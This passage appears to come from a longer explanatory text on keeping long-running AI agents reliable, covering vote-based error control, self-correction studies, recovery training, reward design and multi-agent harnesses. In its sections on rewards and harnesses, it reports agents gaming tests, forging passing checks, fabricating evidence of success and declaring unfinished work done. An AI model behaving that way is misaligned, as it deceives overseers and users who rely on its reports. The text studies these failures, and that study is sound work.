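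The software put the same question to the model several times and accepted an answer once it had k more votes than any other. It then used the accepted position for the next question. To see why this works, suppose the right answer gets each vote with probability p and a single wrong answer gets the rest. For every sequence of votes in which the wrong answer wins by k, there is a mirror-image sequence in which the right answer wins by k, and the mirror image is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. So the probability that the right answer wins is

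1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each vote is 99% accurate and an answer must lead by three votes to win, the wrong answer wins on about one move in a million. The chance of completing a million moves without an error is then only about one in three, but requiring a lead of four raises it to 99%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves. At 99% accuracy per vote, at least a 95% chance of a perfect run requires a lead of three for a thousand moves, four for a million and six for a billion.

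Reliability takes surprisingly few calls this way. Each step takes about k/(2p − 1) calls, only slightly more than k when the model is accurate, and the total for a task with s steps grows in proportion to s × ln(s). With a lead of three, the Hanoi run needed at least three calls per move, or more than 3.1 million in all.

The method depends on splitting the task this finely. If one call had to produce 500 moves at 99% accuracy per move, fewer than 1% of its answers would be entirely right, and the software would need far more calls before enough answers matched. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps per call. At 500 steps, it would be about 150 times as high as with single steps.

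The system finished the puzzle without an error. Most moves needed three votes, but one needed 18. In the sample answers from that position, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg and so picked an illegal move. Nothing about the position looked unusual, and the researchers could not say why it was so much harder than the others.

To make such cases rarer, the software discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens and requested a new one. Long answers usually meant that the model's reasoning had become confused and circular, and about 10% of them were wrong. They were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding suspect answers greatly reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, which is where voting could fail.

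Cognizant, where most of the researchers work, suggests in its announcement *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) that systems built this way could operate across hospitals, factories and government. The puzzle is far removed from such work. The model only had to carry out a strategy it was given, and a short ordinary program could have done the same, as the paper acknowledges. Every move also had one correct answer, written in a fixed format, so counting votes was easy. But two good repairs to the ticket shop's code will rarely match word for word, so a person or another model would have to check which ones amount to the same thing.

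Meyerson and colleagues also began to test tasks without a ready-made plan. They had the model propose ways to break up a multiplication problem, then vote on both the proposals and the answers. With enough votes, it correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers in their test and 95% of the six-digit pairs. This is some evidence that voting can help with planning, though multiplication has exact answers and well-known ways to break it up.

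### When most of the votes are wrong

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step. If the model gives the same wrong answer more than half the time, more votes make the result worse. At 40% accuracy, the right answer wins 23% of the time when the winner needs a lead of three votes, and only 2% when it needs a lead of ten. One such step is enough to ruin a run, even if the model does well on all the others.

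Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. Red and blue checkers start at opposite ends of a row, with one empty cell between them, and must trade places by sliding and jumping. With 13 checkers of each color, the solution takes 195 moves, compared with a million in the Hanoi run. The researchers again supplied the strategy, asked for one move at a time, and accepted a move once it led by three votes. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 checkers of each color, 16% with 12 and none with 13.

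Most moves gave o4-mini no trouble, but it got a few wrong more than half the time, usually because it left out a checker when copying a long row of the same color. By contrast, in the Hanoi puzzle with up to 12 disks, its error rate never exceeded 8% on any move. An average error rate would not have shown this difference, so a team that plans to rely on voting needs to know the error rate on its worst steps.

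Pushkin and Abbé propose a remedy called Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition (LEAD), which restores a little of the context that the model lost when the task was split. LEAD first samples the next move several times and accepts it if all the answers agree. If they differ, it has the model repeatedly work out the next eight moves, starting sometimes from the current position and sometimes from the one before. It discards any sequence that contradicts a move already made and counts each remaining sequence as a vote on the disputed move, until one answer leads by three votes.

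This works because a model can often get a move right by starting earlier, even if it struggles when it starts at that move. On GPT-5.2's hardest move in one version of the puzzle, the model was right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier. With LEAD, o4-mini solved 56% of the puzzles with 12 checkers of each color and 76% of those with 13. Success on the larger puzzle fell back to zero when LEAD no longer combined predictions from different starting points, which suggests that looking further ahead was not enough.

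LEAD used about 7 million tokens to solve a 195-move puzzle with o4-mini, nearly five times as many as plain voting. It also misses errors on which all the first answers agree, because it looks ahead only after a disagreement. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, 17 votes will all agree on it about one time in six. Pushkin and Abbé had this problem with GPT-5.2 on puzzles with 17 checkers of each color. They raised the number of first votes to 70 to make a disagreement more likely. The model then solved 80% of the puzzles, using 21 times as many tokens as plain voting, which solved none.

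Different models struggled with mostly different moves in Checkers Jumping, so a vote among several models might get past the hard steps with less computation. Whether that works on other tasks depends on how often the models make the same errors. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three models on a task outside programming, deciding how to settle bets on real-world events. Each was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but combining the models gained only about one percentage point because they tended to get the same questions wrong. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows mathematically that when agents' errors are correlated, adding more agents to the vote cannot bring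 the majority's error rate down to zero.

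## Do agents notice and repair their own mistakes?

The recovery rate of 30% per step in the three-state model was only an illustration. To repair a mistake, an agent has to detect that something is wrong, find the step or belief that caused it, and correct that cause without spoiling other work. On the refund job, the failed accounts test revealed the mistake and narrowed down its location, so the agent only had to read the accounts code and write a better edit. If no test had covered the accounts, the agent would have had to suspect an edit that looked correct.

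Agents often repair a mistake after a failed test or an error message exposes it, but they usually miss mistakes when they have only their own work to reread. Much of the disagreement about whether language models can correct themselves comes from mixing up these two situations.

### Rereading without new information

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, used the term *intrinsic self-correction* for correction by the model alone, without tools, test results or anyone else's comments. They had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again using that review. After two rounds, accuracy had fallen for every model on every set of questions. GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.9% to 74.7% on school mathematics problems, and GPT-4 from 95.5% to 89.0%. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8%, probably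 because many wrong options looked relevant and the request for a review pushed the model to pick a different one.

Earlier experiments had reported large gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues traced these gains to the answer key. The software had checked the model's answers against the key and stopped as soon as one was right, so the model didn't have to detect its own mistakes and couldn't change a right answer. With the key, GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3% on the mathematics problems and 89.7% on the multiple-choice questions. Without it, the model couldn't judge its own answers well enough to make similar gains.

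A review can also do more harm when the model is strong, because more of its answers are right to begin with. GPT-4 started with about 21 right mathematics answers for every wrong one. By Hegde's inequality, reviewing all of them raises accuracy only if the chance of fixing a wrong answer is more than about 21 times the chance of spoiling a right one. The computing used for reviews could instead produce new answers. With nine responses in total, copies of GPT-3.5 that criticized one another's answers were right 83.0% of the time, while a majority vote over nine independent answers was right 88.2% of the time.

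*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested separately whether models can detect their own errors and whether they can fix them. Three models each attempted 500 of the harder school mathematics problems, and Li then gave each model its own wrong answers. In one test, the model had to judge whether the answer was correct. In another, it had to check its work and fix any errors, either without help or with a hint based on its own attempt to locate the error.

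| Model | Wrong answers | Recognized as wrong | Fixed without a hint | Fixed with its own hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |

Claude 3 Haiku recognized only a tenth of its wrong answers but fixed 29% of them. Li suggests that a model can reach the right answer by solving the problem again, without recognizing the error. The two weaker models fixed fewer errors when given hints, perhaps because the hints pointed to the wrong step. Li writes that hints hurt every model, but DeepSeek fixed more errors with them.

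Li also proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misunderstanding the problem, and that these are harder to self-correct than arithmetic slips. If so, self-correction could become less effective as models improve. The evidence is thin, because DeepSeek's rate is based on five corrections, and its margin of error, from 6% to 35%, includes the rates of both other models. The detection figures are also hard to interpret, because Li tested detection only on wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would have scored 100%.

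These models are all old, and none could run code or look anything up. The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* found that self-correction works on tasks with reliable external feedback, and that large-scale fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) can also make it possible. Both conditions are more common for today's agents, which see the result of every command and are often trained on multi-step tasks.

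### After something visibly fails

For its early 2025 work on time horizons, METR counted what went wrong in a small sample of failed runs. In 12 of its 31 failures, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, such as a command that produced the same error each time. The newer o1 did this in 2 of 32 failures, but it abandoned the task or submitted unchecked work in 16, compared with 8 for GPT-4. Both samples contain only failures, and o1's failures came from harder tasks, so these counts don't show how often either model recovered. They do suggest the newer model was better at reacting to visible failures than at checking work that seemed finished.

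*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,794 runs, both successful and failed, in which seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, attempted 89 tasks in a computer terminal. An AI model drafted the labels for each run, and people checked them against the full run. In 71% of the 610 successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it. Repair attempts typically took 5 steps when they succeeded and 12 when they failed.

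Zhao and colleagues found error messages or other visible signs of trouble in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Agents responded to at least one such sign in 92% of the successful runs, but only 37% of the failed ones. The researchers conclude that recovery depends less on whether an agent receives a signal than on whether it acts on it. These figures probably exaggerate the difference in how often agents responded, because for failed runs the researchers counted only responses made before the point at which they judged, in hindsight, that recovery had become impossible. Half the failed runs had passed that point by about step 12, while the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16, so many of these agents may have had nothing to respond to in time.

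Agents can also misread error messages. One agent had to create a shared folder and tried to use `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights. The command failed because the computer didn't have this program, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder. It created one somewhere else, then checked that the access rules on the misplaced folder were correct. In 24% of failed runs, agents spent most of their remaining steps repairing the wrong problem. This behavior accounted for 39% of all the steps agents took after recovery had become impossible.

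Agents have less need to diagnose their own mistakes when they have a good way to check their work. In Rahman and colleagues' software runs, agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases, judging by their written reasoning, yet they solved the task 72% of the time. Tests exposed the mistakes and confirmed the repairs. Agents operating a computer through a terminal usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19% of their tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute this contrast to the quality of the feedback, but the tasks and models also differed between the two groups, so feedback may not explain the whole gap.

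Finding a mistake is difficult even with the complete run available. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in runs that people had already labeled. The best model identified the exact step in 27% of failed software runs and 32% of failed terminal runs. A model with only 4 billion parameters did better after training on labeled runs. The larger models evidently hadn't gained this skill from their size and general ability, but a modest amount of specific training could teach it.

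### Evidence that goes unused

Some mistakes don't produce an error message until much later. An agent in Zhao and colleagues' study tried to enter the folder that held a project's code, but the command failed without printing anything. The agent assumed it had worked and built a website in the wrong folder. It discovered the mistake at step 23, when it tried to add the pages to the project's history and the software reported that there was no project there.

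When their first mistake produced no visible error, agents in Rahman and colleagues' study caught it in only about one run in seven. In 84% of failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own, so a developer who read only that step would see nothing wrong.

Agents often had the information they needed to catch a mistake but rarely acted on it. Wang and colleagues found that in 68 of their 95 failed runs (72%), some evidence contradicted the original error before the run failed. In 32 of these, the evidence was present when the error first entered. Agents acted on it in 7 of the 68 runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. One agent, whose job was to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

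An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again. None of these responses fully removed the original error, though four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agents took different steps and ended up in the same loop. For example, if the ticket-shop agent believes that the payment company uses euros instead of dollars, rewriting the payment request five times won't fix the error.

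The annotation followed only errors that led to a failure, so these figures don't show that agents almost never repair their errors. When Wang and colleagues compared their labels with earlier human ones, they found several runs in which the agents had repaired one error and then failed because of another. A language model made the annotations, and nobody has yet relabeled a sample by hand to test them. In 59% of the runs with an earlier human label, the model placed the original error within one step of that label, although the model and the human labelers were answering slightly different questions.

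The runs mostly involved answering questions using web searches and code, so unused evidence is a problem outside software repair too. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude models on progressively longer tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As the tasks grew, planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint, became the main causes of failure. A model classified the causes, and its labels agreed well with people's on a sample of 40 runs. An agent that forgets a constraint usually gets no error message when it violates that constraint.

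### Recovery in the models of late 2026

Newer models have become very persistent when they know that something has failed. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) put 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, in the same survival game for seven hours. Each model controlled one character through the same harness, either by giving commands or by writing programs that played for it. The study measured progress from the game server's records, which are harder to dispute than a model's judgment.

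Every character that ran out of food eventually found some and ate it. Every agent that was rejected for choosing an invalid building site eventually started building on a valid one. All but one of the agents that ran short of materials or lost a fight later made an item or won a fight. But the researchers recorded only whether an agent ever recovered from each type of problem. One model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, received 468 rejections for invalid sites before it succeeded. That does little harm in a game, but a payment company might well block a ticket shop that sent it 468 invalid requests.

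The same agents often overlooked things that caused no error. Twelve of the 14 filled no more than two of their five equipment slots, which left them badly prepared for the game's dungeons. Five agents built all 37 pieces of a house. The guide page on building it also explained how to fit a door lock, which needed only two pieces of wood and a stone. Three of them fitted one, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved on as soon as the construction counter reached 37 out of 37.

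An unlocked door may not be a mistake, since the game was open-ended and an agent could reasonably have preferred to do something else. Each model also played only once. The results are good evidence that leading models seldom stay stuck forever on an explicit error, but weaker evidence about unreported errors. They don't provide a recovery rate for the three-state model, which would require counting each agent's mistakes, including those it never noticed.

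### Rewarding recovery

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) did count individual mistakes, but for a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The model worked on two sets of tasks that required many tool calls, including one set that simulated customer service for airlines, shops and telecom companies. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, labeled 19.5% of the steps as wrong. Qwen later repaired 18.7% of those errors. In 14.2% of the runs that contained errors, it repaired all of them. With the 5% chance of permanent failure used earlier, repairing 18.7% of errors corresponds to a recovery rate of only about 1% per step.

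One agent repaired its own mistake while setting a user's budget limit, which was supposed to equal 20,000 Chinese yuan. The agent asked a tool to convert the amount to dollars but set the limit at the same time, so it entered 20,000 instead of 2,857.14. No error message appeared, but the agent reviewed the results, noticed that it had used the wrong currency and corrected the limit.

Reinforcement learning can encourage such behavior without anyone labeling the errors. Suppose a model attempts the refund job eight times during training, and each run scores one point if all forty tests pass at the end and zero otherwise. In two runs, the model gets the edit right immediately. In the other six, it makes the edit that breaks the accounts. It then reruns the tests and repairs the edit in two of those six, and stops in the other four. The average score is half a point. A common training method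 makes actions in above-average runs more likely and actions in below-average runs less likely, so the model becomes more likely to repair the bad edit and less likely to stop after it. Training also discourages the bad edit on balance, because it appears in four failed runs and only two successful ones.

This signal weakens on long tasks. A single point awarded after 200 steps doesn't distinguish the repair that saved the run from the other 199 steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, explains that spreading credit evenly across all steps rewards and penalizes some that had no effect on the outcome. A model also gets less practice at recovery as it learns to avoid errors. That may help explain why, in Li and Cai's experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning reduced Qwen's errors but hardly changed the share of them it repaired.

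ReflectPO gives the agent practice at repairing its mistakes. It looks for runs of the same task that began identically and then diverged, one ending better than the other. A stronger model compares them and writes a hint about what went wrong in the worse run. The software restores that run to a state saved after the bad decision, adds the hint and lets the agent continue. It rewards the agent according to how much the outcome improves. The software removes the hint before updating the model, so the model learns to make the repair without it. A second version looks for runs in which the agent looped.

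Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, ReflectPO raised the share of repaired errors by 2.5 percentage points and the share of fully repaired runs by 2.7 points. Overall task scores rose more, from 41.3 to 45.4. About half of that gain came from a better way of assigning credit to individual steps, which the researchers also tested without the recovery practice. After training, the model still left about four in five of its errors unrepaired, according to the judge. A larger model might learn more from the same practice, but recovery was measured only on Qwen3-8B.

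### Rewarding whatever passes

Each of the eight training runs earned a point if the tests passed, whether or not the refunds were right. Suppose another run deletes the three failing tests. If the scoring software runs only the remaining 37, this run earns the same point as one that fixes the code. If deleting tests is easier than understanding the accounts code, it will succeed more often and training will make it more common. Keeping the scoring tests out of the agent's reach prevents this, but the agent could still write code that handles the forty tested cases and gets every other refund wrong.

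Ordinary software tests are often too weak to prevent this. Chen and colleagues describe a manual inspection of supposedly successful repairs in SWE-bench, a widely used collection of real software problems. About 31% of the repairs passed only because the tests were too weak, and in another 33%, the problem report or its comments already contained the solution. Excluding both groups lowered one leading system's success rate from 12.5% to 4.0%. Those scores come from an early generation of agents. A bad repair that passes weak tests isn't necessarily an attempt to cheat, but in training it would have earned the full reward.

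Some agents go further and fake success. Rahman and colleagues found agents that wrote placeholder solutions, pretended to have finished a run or forged a passing check, most often in open-ended tasks where no automatic check would expose them. In Zhao and colleagues' study, agents fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after the point where the agent could no longer recover.

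A reward based only on the final result could encourage the fabrication, though neither study shows that reinforcement learning caused it. Under such a reward, an agent that admits it couldn't fix the accounts gets nothing, while one that hides the failure gets a full point if the checker misses it and nothing if the checker catches it.

Rewarding individual steps gives more detailed feedback, but someone has to judge which steps are good. Chen and colleagues cite an influential mathematics experiment that needed 800,000 human judgments of reasoning steps. A model trained to find errors could supply these judgments with less human labor, but its own reward can also be flawed. Suppose the reward is the average of two percentages: the share of correct steps it labels correct and the share of wrong steps it labels wrong. A model that labels every step correct scores 100% on the first and 0%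 on the second, so it gets half the maximum reward without finding any mistakes. Rahman and colleagues avoided this by multiplying the two shares, so a model that approves everything gets no reward.

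## What setup keeps an agent on course for hours?

Moving the ticket shop to a new payment company would fill the agent's context window several times over. Osmani quotes Anthropic's comparison of such work to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous one. A human team in that position would leave notes, hand over working code and have a colleague check the result, and harnesses for long runs now have agents do much the same.

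### One cycle of a long run

Anthropic's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* (2025) starts from three common failures. Agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway, leaving broken code and no notes to explain it. Later agents saw how much was already built and declared the project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them end to end.

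In the harness that Anthropic built in response, a first agent runs once, expands the request into a list of features and writes a script that starts the project. The harness then wakes a coding agent again and again, each time in a new session. On the ticket shop, one session might go like this:

1. The agent starts with an empty context window and reads the feature list and the progress notes. The notes say that card payments work, and that reusing the old refund code failed because the new company counts in cents.
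2. It chooses one unfinished item, refunds.
3. It changes the code.
4. It runs the tests, including the ones for card payments.
5. It saves a version of the code.
6. It marks refunds as done and adds to the notes.
7. The session ends, and the harness starts another with an empty context.

Each part guards against a different kind of error, and each leaves a gap.

| Part of the cycle | Error it guards against | What can still get through |
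|---|---|---|
| Reading the notes | Redoing finished work or retrying a failed approach | A false note |
| One item at a time | Running out of context with code half built | Parts that work alone but not together |
| Tests | New code that breaks old code | Cases nobody tested |
| Saved version | An edit the agent can't untangle | Errors already in the saved version |
| Empty context | Repeating the pattern of earlier mistakes | The loss of anything the notes left out |

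The saved version is a *checkpoint*, a state the run can return to after a failure. A four-hour run that crashes at a random moment loses on average two hours of work without checkpoints, or seven and a half minutes with a checkpoint every fifteen minutes. Osmani recommends saving after every few units of work, because saving at every step is excessive and saving only at the end is useless.

The notes are the weakest part. A false note that refunds work can mislead the agent in every later session, as the false count did in Serval's experiment, so it helps to record which test passed as well. Anthropic's harness includes an instruction that removing or editing tests is unacceptable, but an agent could still disobey it.

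Programmers can build a simpler version, known as the Ralph loop, in an evening. A short script picks the next task from a list, calls the agent, runs the checks, records what happened and repeats.

### Summaries and fresh starts

In compaction, a harness summarizes the older part of the record and lets the same agent carry on, instead of emptying the context for a fresh start. According to Anthropic's 2026 post on harness design, compaction preserves continuity, while a fresh start works only if the notes contain everything the next agent needs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed fresh starts because it wrapped up its work early when it seemed to be nearing the limit of its context window, and compaction didn't fix this. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had the problem, so Anthropic dropped the fresh starts and ran the whole job as one session with compaction.

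Both methods discard information before anyone knows what will matter. For example, an agent may have a rule that refunds above $500 need a manager's approval. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping that rule, the rule has less than a 50% chance of surviving 14 summaries. Osmani describes whole goals gradually being lost this way. A goal is safer in a separate file that the agent rereads and the harness never summarizes.

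Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) describes a more general remedy. The harness stores the full session log outside the context window, and the agent can look up any part of it, such as the events just before a particular action. The agent can therefore recover information lost from its context, but it will look only if it suspects something is missing.

### A separate judge

Agents asked to grade their own work tend to praise it, even when a person can easily see it is mediocre. Anthropic found it much easier to make a second agent skeptical than the first one self-critical. Its 2026 harness had three agents. A planner turned a request of a few sentences into a full specification, a generator wrote the program, and an evaluator tested it.

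The generator and evaluator worked through the program in chunks. Before each chunk, they agreed in writing on what "done" would mean, and for one chunk they listed 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicked through the running program as a user would and graded it. If any grade fell below a set threshold, the generator had to try again.

An Anthropic engineer gave this harness and a single agent the same one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. The single agent's program looked right, but the characters in its games didn't respond to any keys. The harness produced games that the engineer could play, though one level had a wall too high to jump. The harness run cost more than twenty times as much. The comparison covers only one run of each, judged by the person who built the harness. The planner had also asked for far more features than the single agent attempted, so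 the improvement can't all be attributed to the evaluator.

The evaluator judged poorly at first. It found real faults, then came up with reasons to approve the work anyway. The engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times before its grades seemed reasonable.

With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the check after each chunk with a single check at the end. A music production program took about four hours and $124 to build. The evaluator still found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record anything. Anthropic concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when the model can't do a task reliably alone, and that the set of such tasks changes with each new model.

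An evaluator is less dependable on matters of taste. For web pages, Anthropic split "good design" into four criteria, including originality and ease of use, and had the generator revise each page 5 to 15 times. Scores generally rose and then leveled off, but the engineer sometimes preferred a middle version over the last one. For the music program, the evaluator couldn't hear the songs.

Running a business gives even less immediate feedback. In Anthropic's Project Vend, which Osmani describes briefly, Claude ran a real vending business in an office for a month, setting prices, managing stock and dealing with suppliers. The first phase failed, and the second went much better. A shopkeeper who prices drinks too low sees only a disappointing balance weeks later, which many other decisions could also explain. A harness can make an agent reread its goals and accounts, but it can't test whether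 today's prices are right.

### When to stop

A harness has to keep the agent from stopping too early and from never stopping. To prevent early stopping, Osmani recommends writing testable completion conditions before the run begins, so that the agent can't redefine "done" along the way. Some versions of the Ralph loop also ask the agent whether it has really finished each time it says it's done.

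A loop that continues even when the agent reports that it is finished needs another limit, such as a maximum number of steps or a spending cap. Osmani warns that without one, an agent can use up a week's budget in an afternoon. A limit on repeated failures would also help with agents like the one that kept choosing invalid building sites in the survival game.

The harness also has to keep track of time. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, found that Claude would spend hours running tests if he let it, so he added an option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. His loop had no exit condition, though it once ended by accident when an agent shut down the program running it.

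### Resuming a run and correcting it

On a run that lasts days, the computer may fail. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, published on the programmer Martin Fowler's site, gives the example of an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery. In that time its process may restart, calls to suppliers may fail, and messages may arrive late, twice or not at all.

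Under *durable execution*, the software records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, it reruns the program from the beginning but skips the completed steps and uses their recorded results. An agent that had three quotes before the crash still has the same three afterwards. Reusing the model's recorded answers is also important because, according to the software blog morling.dev, calling a model again is slow and costly and may produce a different answer.

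Resuming a run restores its state, including any errors. If the ticket-shop agent had wrongly decided before the crash that the payment company uses euros, durable execution would restore that mistake. To correct an error, something has to identify it and then either return the run to a state before the error or repair the current state.

Resuming can also create errors. Suppose the agent tells the payment company to refund a customer $80. The company sends the money, but the agent's computer crashes before recording the result. After restarting, the agent finds no record of the refund and requests it again, so the customer receives another $80. Microsoft's *Introducing Azure Durable Task for Pydantic AI agents* (tamirdresher, 2026) warns that work interrupted before its result is saved may run again, and that recovery doesn't guarantee that an outside action happens exactly once.

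A lost connection causes the same trouble without a crash. Loop & Retry's *The timeout that might have worked* (2026) notes that most retry code allows for only two outcomes, success and failure. When a request times out, the agent doesn't know which occurred. It should check whether the customer has received the refund before deciding whether to send it again. An *idempotent* operation, which has the same effect however often the agent repeats it, is better still. If each refund has its own reference number and the payment company ignores numbers it has already processed, the agent can safely repeat the request.

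Circumstances also change while an agent waits. In Prakash's example, a supplier may raise the price after the agent has placed the order, so the manager's approval no longer covers what the company will pay. The record of that approval is still accurate, but an agent that relies on it without checking the current price will spend more than the manager approved.

Returning to a checkpoint undoes changes to files, but it can't recall an email or a payment. Bartak (2026), in *"Canceled" Doesn't Mean It Didn't Happen*, distinguishes restoring an earlier state from compensating for an action, for example by asking a customer to return an $80 overpayment. Restoring a file can also erase edits a colleague made after the checkpoint, unless the software checks for newer changes at the moment it writes.

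### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes how 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions a processor can run. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build Linux for three kinds of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most standard test suites.

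No agent was in charge. Each worked on its own copy of the code, claimed a task by writing a small file in a shared folder, and merged its changes with the other agents' changes. Its session then ended, and a new one started with an empty context. The average session cost about $10. It read about a million tokens and wrote about 70,000, partly because each new agent had to familiarize itself with the project.

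Carlini left the compiler's code to the agents and put most of his effort into the tests and feedback they received. He found good test collections, watched for recurring mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added stricter automatic checks on every change. The $20,000 covered the model but none of his work.

The 16 agents got stuck when they started building Linux. Until then, each could choose a different failing test, but building Linux was a single huge task, so they all ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's fixes.

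Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. His new test built most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the result worked, the fault wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had built. If it failed, the test switched some of those files back to GCC, repeating this until it had narrowed down the fault. This let each agent look for a different bug. Some files worked separately but failed in pairs, so the agents needed a further search to find those pairs.

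The finished compiler has serious limits. Even with every optimization on, the programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's do with none. One small part of Linux for ordinary PCs must fit in 32 kilobytes, but Claude's version took up more than 60, so GCC compiles that part instead. Carlini tried hard to fix several such problems but didn't fully succeed, because new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked.

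Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes a review by Chris Lattner, who created the compiler project LLVM. Lattner called the code a "competent textbook implementation", comparable to the work of a strong undergraduate team. That is impressive for two weeks, but a C compiler suits agents unusually well because large test collections already exist and GCC provides a working reference that can check any file. A company replacing its payment system has neither. Carlini was uneasy about programmers releasing software they had never personally verified, since passing tests can make a job look finished when it isn't.

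### A week-long browser

In January 2026, agents at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, spent a week building a web browser called FastRender. They wrote over a million lines of code and used trillions of tokens, hundreds of times as many as the compiler project used. Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, describes in *Towards self-driving codebases* (2026) how several earlier designs failed.

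In the first multi-agent version, agents of equal rank coordinated through a shared file, which each had to lock before changing. They held the locks too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents did only as much work as one to three would have. They also chose small, safe changes, and none of them took on the difficult parts. A later version gave one agent too many jobs. That agent paused at random, did its workers' tasks itself and announced that the project was finished when it wasn't.

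In the final version, a planner owned the whole project and wrote no code. It could give part of the project to a subplanner, which then owned that part. Each worker completed one task on its own copy of the code and sent back a report with any concerns. Most runs peaked at several hundred agents, which together saved up to about 1,000 changes an hour.

Lin's team deliberately allowed errors in some of those changes. When every change had to be perfect, one typo could halt the system because many agents tried to fix it at once and got in one another's way. When the team relaxed the rule, the number of errors stayed small and steady because other agents soon fixed them.

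If agents make 1,000 changes an hour, 3% of those changes introduce an error, and each error takes an hour to fix, the code will contain about 30 errors at any time, however long the run lasts. But if the agents never notice one error in ten, about 500 of these will have built up after a week. Lin therefore suggests having an agent regularly take a snapshot of the code and clean it up before release.

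The blog post *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (emsh.cat, 2026) criticized the project for lacking such a version. People who tried to compile the browser had reported dozens of errors, and the agents had recently merged changes while automatic checks were failing. The post argued that anyone claiming to have built a browser should at least be able to compile it and load a simple page. Lin's tolerance for errors may explain the failing checks, but it doesn't answer the complaint that Cursor announced a result outsiders couldn't reproduce.

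Willison covered these early doubts in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* and then managed to build the browser. Cursor's chief executive had said only that it "kind of works", and Lin told Willison that the team never meant it to be usable software. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) described it as buggy, incomplete and expensive to produce. The experiment is good evidence that agents can keep a huge project moving for a week, but much weaker evidence that they can complete one.

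"Without human intervention" also needs a qualification, because Lin's team revised the instructions between runs, although they didn't intervene once a run had started. The first browser's architecture couldn't be extended into a complete browser, which Lin blamed on the original specification. Agents also spent time on obscure features, ignored speed until the team demanded it, and used ready-made components in a browser they were supposed to write from scratch. Later instructions addressed these problems one by one.

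### Who checks the whole?

Dividing a job among agents makes each part easier to keep track of, but may leave no agent responsible for the finished product. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with Claude models by comparing a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The manager split the task into eight parts, and the programmers couldn't talk to one another.

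In one task, the agents wrote a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which the instructions described as fatal if missed. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. In the test group of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within the budget.

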